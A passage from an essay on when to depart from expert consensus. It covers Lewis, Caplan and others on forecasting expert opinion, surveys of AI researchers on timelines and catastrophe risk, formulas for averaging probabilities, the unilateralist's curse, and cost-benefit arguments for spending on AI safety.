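Lewis also tells a fable about perfect judges who all agree. Overnight they lose some of their abilities, some more than others, and forget what they believed. To recover the lost belief, they can check whether those who kept the most ability lean in one direction compared with the rest, and go further in that direction. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the median risk estimate was 5% among those who had thought little about the subject and 9% among those who had thought about it a lot. By this method, you might predict that the median among even better-informed researchers would be slightly above 9%, unless the gap exists only because worried people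 think about the subject more.

In *The Anti-Hansonian Heuristic*, the economist Bryan Caplan says he often disagrees with people who know more than he does, such as specialists in competition law who have read far more recent research. He asks them to predict what he would think if he had read everything they have. They rarely answer that he would agree with them, and Caplan takes this to mean that their extra knowledge isn't the real reason for the disagreement. About one time in ten, the other person insists that Caplan would change his mind, and if he trusts them, he adjusts his view immediately. He can also occasionally ask to see the evidence and check whether he reacts as they predicted.

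Suppose you think a claim is 30% likely to be true, and an expert says that reading the literature would raise your estimate to 80%. If you think there is a 70% chance that the expert is right, and that otherwise you would stay at 30%, you should raise your estimate to 65% now.

Caplan's method is weak because it predicts his own future opinion, not the experts'. A stubborn person could correctly predict that no amount of reading would change their mind, whether or not they were right. Caplan admits that his method lets everyone keep treating their own starting point as special, and half-jokingly adds that his really is. Lewis would reply that if you and an expert would still disagree after reading the same things, one of you is misjudging what you read, and it could easily be you. Caplan's question is more useful for finding evidence you should defer to than for justifying a decision to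 ignore the rest.

### How these forecasts go wrong

Predicting that other people will eventually agree with you is easy and flattering. If your impression is 60% and the experts are at 5%, you can tell yourself that they are 90% likely to reach 60% once they understand the arguments, and otherwise stay at 5%. The rule then gives you 54.5%, so you have hardly deferred to them. A forecast of expert opinion should rely on evidence about how experts change their minds, such as how they responded the last time they saw similar results, rather than on how convincing you find the arguments.

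Experts can also change their minds because of fashion. Employers may favour one view, or a few famous people may adopt it and others follow. Only the part of the change that you expect to come from evidence justifies updating now. If the experts in the first example reach 15% but half of the rise is fashion, you would believe only 10%, so your probability today would be 7.5% instead of 10%. If experts start forecasting one another's opinions and moving early, a fashion could spread because people expected it to.

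A third danger is assuming that a trend will continue. Once experts have fully adjusted their views to a surprise, the next surprise is as likely to reverse that change as to extend it. A past change helps predict another only if experts haven't finished reacting, or if they regularly react too little.

You can guard against all three by publishing a dated forecast about a named survey. For example, you might give a 70% chance that by the end of 2027 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, answering the same question as in 2026, will expect artificial general intelligence before 2045. The forecast should also include the probability that the panel's expected date will become later. If you have no idea what the panel will say, you can't adopt its future opinion. Choosing a survey that follows the same people also helps.

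*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how misleading it can be to compare estimates from different groups of people. Before the talk at Harvard in March 2026, the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. The AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The two groups were very different and the wording differed slightly, so the gap does not show that estimates rose about tenfold in under three years.

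### How surveyed opinion has changed

AI researchers' forecasts moved much earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart according to AI Impacts. Grace and colleagues found that the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The corresponding date for the automation of every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

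Extending that trend wouldn't be sensible, because two more moves of 13 years would put human-level AI in 2021. The second survey also reached researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two, so some of the change could reflect who was asked. Forecast dates haven't always moved earlier, either. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an older survey's median date of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, earlier than the 2060 that researchers gave in 2022. The respondents and definitions were different, but anyone who had read the two results as a trend would have expected dates to keep getting later.

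A survey's headline date also depends on how the answers are analysed. Each researcher gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). To get a single date, analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgment. A forecast of a future survey's result should therefore specify the method of analysis.

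AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but appears not to have published the full results by December 2026. When a forum user asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace replied in July 2025 that they "should be out soon". Three months later, AI Impacts still described them as coming soon.

The best recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people the same question in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

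| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are small. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. But the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Lewis recommends looking for this kind of movement, and it supports the experts' higher estimate. When the institute asked in 2026 about the date of artificial general intelligence, the superforecasters' median was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

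### Will experts expect powerful AI sooner?

There are good reasons to predict that the panel's dates will move earlier. One comes from the 2026 survey. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. When the survey opened in April, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a new record of just over three hours. From there, the record would reach eight hours by mid-2030 even if it doubled only about once every three years. Many panelists had probably answered before they saw the new figure, and they will presumably take it into account next time.

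The panel also answered before AI's run of mathematical results in autumn 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. According to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026. The quarter who gave 30% have the most reason to change their minds, though solving a mathematical problem is only part of what the panel means by artificial general intelligence.

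Experts may also react too little to each new result. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that the speed of progress keeps surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". She was commenting on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. If her forecasts were well balanced, progress should be slower than she expects about half the time. If surprises were independent, the chance of six in a row on the fast side would be 1 in 64. They aren't independent, and people remember surprises better than correct predictions, but her experience fits the forecasting results, in which most people underestimated progress.

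One well-known commentator, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, has already shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* why he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the top experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

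But the same results don't change everyone's forecast as much. Later that month, in a debate that Patel published, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. So it would be rash to predict that most experts will soon agree with Patel. Still, Erdil's date is 76 years earlier than the date the researchers gave in 2023 for automating every occupation.

For the timing claim, this test therefore supports a modest departure from the latest expert figures. The panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2039. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that its next answers will imply 35%, a 30% chance that they will still imply 20%, and a 10% chance that they will imply 10%. Your estimate now should then be 28%, the average of those figures weighted by their chances. To reach 80% this way, you would have to be confident of a far larger change than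 any the panel has yet made.

### Will experts become more worried about catastrophe?

The surveys show no such movement on catastrophe. The median chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, although their forecast dates for human-level AI moved much closer between the two surveys. AI Impacts reports the same median for 2016. Anyone who predicted during those seven years that the typical AI researcher would soon become alarmed was wrong.

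That could have changed since 2023. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories in July 2026 included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of a "real risk" that AI's capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. But the statement gives no probability, and many signatories may have held this view for years. The survey Sandle reported in November was about slowing AI development, so it is no easier to convert into a probability of catastrophe.

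The waterfall example gives a better reason to expect some rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considers catastrophe more likely if AI progress is rapid, so its members should become more worried if they see rapid progress. But they have already estimated the risk in that case, and their median was only 10% by 2100.

Suppose you start from the researchers' 5% and think there is a one-in-four chance that they will say 40% after seeing much more capable systems. If they would otherwise stay at 5%, your own estimate should be about 14% now. To justify 40% now, you would need to be almost certain that their estimate will rise that far, and it has never moved by nearly that much. The same reasoning limits how low a confident sceptic's estimate can be. If you see a 10% chance that experts you would trust will later say 5%, you can't consistently put the risk below 0.5% today.

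## Combining the tests into a degree of belief and a decision

Most people who apply the tests will get mixed results. An outsider might have a plausible explanation of how the experts went wrong and a good record on similar questions, but no feedback on this one and only a vague idea of where expert opinion is heading. There are at least three ways to turn mixed results into a degree of belief.

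### A checklist, a running total or a cautious discount

The strictest way to combine the tests is as a checklist, where you depart from the experts only if you pass every test. This is the right way to treat some failures. For example, if the experts have already seen your new evidence and found it weak, a good account of their incentives isn't enough to justify departing from them.

But a checklist that requires passing every test rejects too many sound departures, meaning those where your impression is closer to the truth than the experts' view. Suppose sound departures pass each of eight tests 90% of the time, mistaken ones pass each 50% of the time, and the results are independent. Only 0.4% of the mistaken departures would pass all eight, but only 43% of the sound ones would too. The catastrophe claim could never pass, whether or not it is true, because nobody can get feedback on human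 extinction.

The second way is to treat each result as evidence about how much weight your impression deserves. Muehlhauser seems to have had something like this in mind in *Is my view contrarian?*, where he called his approach "a kind of model combination and adjustment" and left the details for a later post. With the same invented figures, each pass multiplies the odds that your departure is sound by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and each failure multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1/0.5). If one departure in twenty is sound to begin with, the results are:

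| Tests passed | Chance that the departure is sound |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 85% |
| 7 of 7, with one test impossible to apply | 76% |
| 7 of 8 | 39% |
| 6 of 8 | 7% |

Failing a test still lowers the odds a great deal, but a test you can't apply lowers them much less. Because you are scoring yourself, you can be a little too generous on each test, and these small errors compound into a lot of unearned confidence. If each pass really deserved a multiplier of 1.4, someone who passed all eight tests would have a 44% chance of being right to depart, not 85%.

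Lewis uses the tests in a third way, to lower your confidence in the consensus, usually without moving you to the other side. In the terms used here, the chance that a departure is sound stays below 50% even for a very good contrarian. Minority views can still get very different probabilities. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives a 10% chance to libertarian free will, the view that we have free choices and that determinism is therefore false, because a fair number of able philosophers accept it. It gives 1 in 100,000 to cold fusion, whose supporters Lewis considers much worse judges than the scientists who reject it.

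Lewis's caution helps correct for generous marking. But if you treated it as a fixed ceiling, you would stay with the experts even after finding that two columns in their dataset were swapped. It also helps less when the experts are divided and there is no consensus to defer to. The running total seems the best basis for a calculation, with Lewis's view as a check. If your total is well above 50%, the first thing to suspect is your marking.

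### Which results to count once, and which to trust most

A running total goes wrong if you count the same evidence twice. This is most likely to happen with the tests of whether you can explain the experts' error and whether anyone gains by correcting it. If you think advisers recommend bad funds because they earn commission on them, the commission explains both the error and why it lasts, so you have passed only one test. Counting it as two would multiply the odds by 3.24 instead of 1.8. The tests count separately only when different facts support them, for example when a statistical slip caused the error and nobody corrected it because journals don't reward people for rechecking old papers.

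Some tests can stand in for others. If you have beaten the experts on fifty similar questions, counting all your misses, you hardly need to know why they were wrong. If a shampoo works every time you use it and the problem returns every time you stop, your dermatologist's incentives don't matter much. If you side with a large minority of the experts, you can usually assume some of them have examined the question. But an explanation of the experts' error can't replace a track record, because people can find such explanations as easily for false views as for true ones. Nothing can replace finding the right experts, since all the later comparisons depend on it.

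Feedback and a full record are the hardest results to fake, even to yourself, because other people can check them. There is also good evidence that accuracy lasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that in forecasting tournaments, forecasters' accuracy in one season had an average correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, but only 0.13 with the accuracy of each individual forecast. So a record predicts how someone will do over many questions much better than it predicts whether they are right about the one you care about.

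### Two formulas for an average

Once you have a weight for your impression, you can average it with the experts' view. Let p be your impression, q the experts' probability, w the weight on your impression and P the result. The simplest method is linear averaging:

P = w × p + (1 − w) × q

The main alternative averages the logarithms of the odds, which comes to the same thing as multiplying the odds after raising each to the power of its weight:

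P / (1 − P) = [p / (1 − p)]^w × [q / (1 − q)]^(1 − w)

Suppose your impression is that an event has a 50% chance, and the experts say 5%. Your odds are 1 to 1 and theirs are 1 to 19.

| Weight on your impression | Linear average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 7% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 19% |
| 80% | 41% | 36% |

The log-odds average is always lower here because it gives more weight to probabilities closer to zero or one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this as a strength, since an expert who calls something very unlikely may know something that rules it out.

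### How to choose between them

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right formula depends on how the estimates are related. Linear averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and you don't know which. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if they mean the one in Massachusetts. If the two meanings are equally likely, its overall chance is 55%. Log-odds averaging is correct when, for instance, both estimates repeat the same evidence.

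Neither average is correct when two people have entirely separate evidence. If both start at 50% and each reaches 80% from independent observations, Tammet and colleagues calculate that the combined probability is 94%, higher than either estimate. Their rule is to multiply the two people's odds and then divide once by the odds both started from. If you and the experts both started at 1%, and independent evidence moved you to 50% and them to 5%, the combined probability would be about 84%. People who disagree about AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so an average is much more suitable for them.

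*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear method with a similar case. In its example, one expert says 10% and another says 1%, and you know nothing about the subject or about which of them to trust. The linear average is 5.5% and the log-odds average is about 3.2%. The choice of method matters far more when one estimate is tiny. Suppose one engineer says a bridge has a 20% chance of collapsing today and another says one in a billion. The linear average is 10%, and the log-odds average is about 1 in 63,000. If you think either engineer could have made a gross error, you should stay off the bridge.

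You can also choose an averaging method by how you would score the forecast afterwards. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, imagine a meteorologist whose three equally trusted models give a hurricane a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of hitting Miami. The linear average is 35% and the log-odds average is about 31%. They prove that linear averaging matches scores that square the gap between forecast and outcome, while log-odds averaging matches a score that uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are very different under the logarithmic score but nearly the same under the squared score. If the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters to your decision, that is a reason to average log-odds.

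Neyman and Roughgarden also point out that the logarithmic method conveniently gives the same result whether you update on new evidence before or after averaging, while the linear method does not. If everyone learns something that doubles the odds, the log-odds average of 50% and 5%, with equal weights, rises from 19% to 31% in either order. The linear average rises to 43% if you average first, but to 38% if you and the experts update first and you keep the same weights.

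In practice, the formulas often perform about equally well. *ForecastBench* (2024) compared four ways of combining forecasts from leading AI models and found average squared errors between 0.194 and 0.197, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that log-odds averaging did not consistently beat linear averaging across repeated runs of an AI forecaster.

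The weight usually matters more than the formula. In the table above, changing the formula moves the result by at most 9 percentage points, while raising the weight from 10% to 80% moves it by about 30. The exception is again when one side's estimate is close to zero. In the 2023 project with sceptics and people worried about AI, the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. With equal weights, the linear average is 10% and the log-odds average is 1.7%.

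But setting the weight precisely probably isn't worthwhile. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that simple averages with equal weights often beat elaborate weighting schemes, partly because people estimate the weights wrongly. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must be surprisingly different to affect accuracy meaningfully. These findings mostly concern similar statistical models, whose forecasts differ much less than 50% and 5% do. Still, they suggest choosing between rough weights such as 10%, 50% and 80%, rather than between 37% and 42%. They don't imply that you deserve as much weight as a whole field. If you are as good a judge as each of 19 experts, weighting everyone equally gives you a weight of 5%.

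The running total of test results fits most naturally into the linear formula. If either you or the experts have understood the question, the weight on your impression is the chance that your departure is sound. Someone who passed seven of the eight tests would give their own impression a weight of 39%. If their impression was 50% and the experts' estimate was 5%, their degree of belief should be about 23%.

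### When a weak belief is enough to act on

How confident you need to be depends on what you plan to do. If an action costs C and brings a benefit B when you are right, it is worth taking when your probability of being right is higher than C/B. Suppose 130 light bulbs cost £400, and relief from a winter's depression is worth £4,000 to the buyer. The bulbs are then worth buying if their chance of working is above 10%. A modest person who thinks the chance is 15% and an enthusiast who thinks it is 70% should both buy them, and within weeks both will know more about whether the bulbs work.

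Yudkowsky complains in *Living in an Inadequate World* that some people would never try this, because they assume that if it worked, a diligent researcher would already have tried it. That assumption is a fair reason to lower your estimate of the chance that it works, but not a good reason to forgo a cheap trial that you can stop at any time.

A similar argument applies to choosing what to study. In *Prefer Contrarian Questions*, Hanson recommends disagreeing with academics about which questions deserve attention, while using standard assumptions and methods to answer them. Academics tend to cluster around recent topics and topics that let them show off difficult methods, so an outsider can plausibly find a neglected question. Hanson followed this advice by studying the social effects of brain emulations (computer copies of human brains), a topic almost nobody else worked on. He loses little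 accuracy by being a contrarian if only his choice of question is unusual.

Decisions that are hard to reverse need more care. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* suggests that before a big step such as changing career, you may do better to wait a while after your beliefs first support it, in case they change back. With a new moral concern, Lewis thinks it may instead be wise to take precautions before you are convinced.

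### When several people can each act alone

An action that affects other people raises a further problem if any one of several people could take it without the others' consent. The most confident person will act first, and is likely to be the one who has overestimated the benefits most. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if everyone involved cares only about the common good and nobody is biased.

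In their model, N people each estimate the value of an action whose true value is V. Each estimate is V plus a random error, and everyone acts if their own estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the probability that at least one person acts is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the action is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. The effect is smaller if people tend to make the same errors, because they will then mostly act or hold back together.

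In 1859 many people could have introduced rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, did so because he thought a few would do little harm and would be nice to hunt. They became a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland.

One remedy is to ask what you should believe if you are the most optimistic person in the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if good and bad actions are equally common, and errors in people's estimates vary as much as the actions' true values, two people should each act only when they estimate an action's value to be above 0.54. For four people, the threshold is about 1. They also suggest following existing laws and customs, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. You can do any of these while keeping your own opinion, which they summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when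 they agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers together. They agreed on guidelines at a conference the next year.

The historical record is the main argument against this advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted alone have mostly done good, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. They add that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. Both sides have a point, and whether to act alone depends largely on how bad the worst outcome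 could be. A mistaken leak can damage a government, but a scientist who mistakenly publishes how to make a deadly virus could kill millions.

The unilateralist's curse applies to both sides of the dispute about AI. If several companies could each release a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release it first, and commercial pressure makes this worse. A worried employee who is considering sabotage should notice that hundreds of colleagues have the same access and have not done it. Explaining the worry publicly is much less risky, because other people can judge the argument before anyone acts on it.

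### Precautions that make sense at the experts' own numbers

You may not need to depart from the experts to support precautions against an AI catastrophe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

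He then derives a rule for the share of income, s, that a society should spend on reducing the risk:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and Jones uses a low figure of 0.01. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of a remaining life at 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of GDP a year could be justified. His fuller model gives 15.8% with its standard assumptions, and at least 1% in most of the cases he tries. These estimates don't count the welfare of future generations. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without special concern for the distant future.

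The weakest number in Jones's calculation is the effectiveness of the spending, which nobody has measured. His standard case assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He finds that spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and the money does little good. He also assumes that the danger comes within a decade or two, while most expert estimates run to 2100. If the risk over his period were 0.1%, the simple rule would give about 0.18% of GDP, or roughly $150 a year for each American. That could still pay for a lot of safety research and testing.

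A departure from the experts therefore matters mainly for measures that are worthwhile at your probability but not at theirs. Suppose the drawbacks of a testing programme are as bad as a 0.1-percentage-point increase in the chance of catastrophe, and the programme cuts the existing risk by a tenth. It is then worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. The drawbacks of a long halt to AI development might be as bad as a 5-point increase, and if the halt cut the risk by half, it would be worthwhile above 10%. Someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' 5% should therefore support the programme and oppose the halt, while someone at 23% should support both. If the halt were only worthwhile above 20%, a person who gives equal weight to their own impression of 50% and the experts' 5% would support it using a linear average but oppose it using a log-odds average.

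A halt could mean giving up very large benefits. Jones mentions his earlier finding that a fairly large risk of extinction can be worth accepting if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. So justifying a halt takes a higher probability of catastrophe than justifying work to make AI safer, and also some confidence that the halt would work.

### When the probabilities rest on weak evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this whole way of making policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think forecasters are turning speculation into numbers that look more solid than they are. They accept that concrete evidence of an extinction risk may come too late. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, which is why governments spend little time on the risk of an alien invasion.

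The objection is very strong when the probability is tiny. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, so anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could demand a share of the budget. Nobody can tell one in ten million from one in ten billion just by thinking about it, yet at one in ten billion the expected deaths would be less than one.

Lewis, who put the chance that God exists at 10%, faced a version of this problem. Carl Shulman suggested that this might commit him to funding theological research to look for a way to obtain infinite value. Lewis replied that almost no believers recommend it. His reply suggests that it is useful to ask what people who accept a claim think we should do about it. Most people who accept the catastrophe claim do recommend precautions, although they disagree about which ones.

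A 5% risk is also much larger than one in ten million, and few astronomers would put the chance of an alien invasion anywhere near 5%. But the 5% comes partly from researchers who had hardly thought about the question, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it can't support fine distinctions. However, someone who considers the estimates worthless also has no basis for saying that the true risk is negligible.

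It helps to check how far wrong the probability could be before your decision would change. The testing programme is worthwhile at any risk above 1%, so it would still be worthwhile if the researchers' 5% estimate were four times the true risk. The halt is worthwhile only if the true risk is above 10%, so anyone who proposes it needs evidence that the experts have underestimated the risk by more than half.
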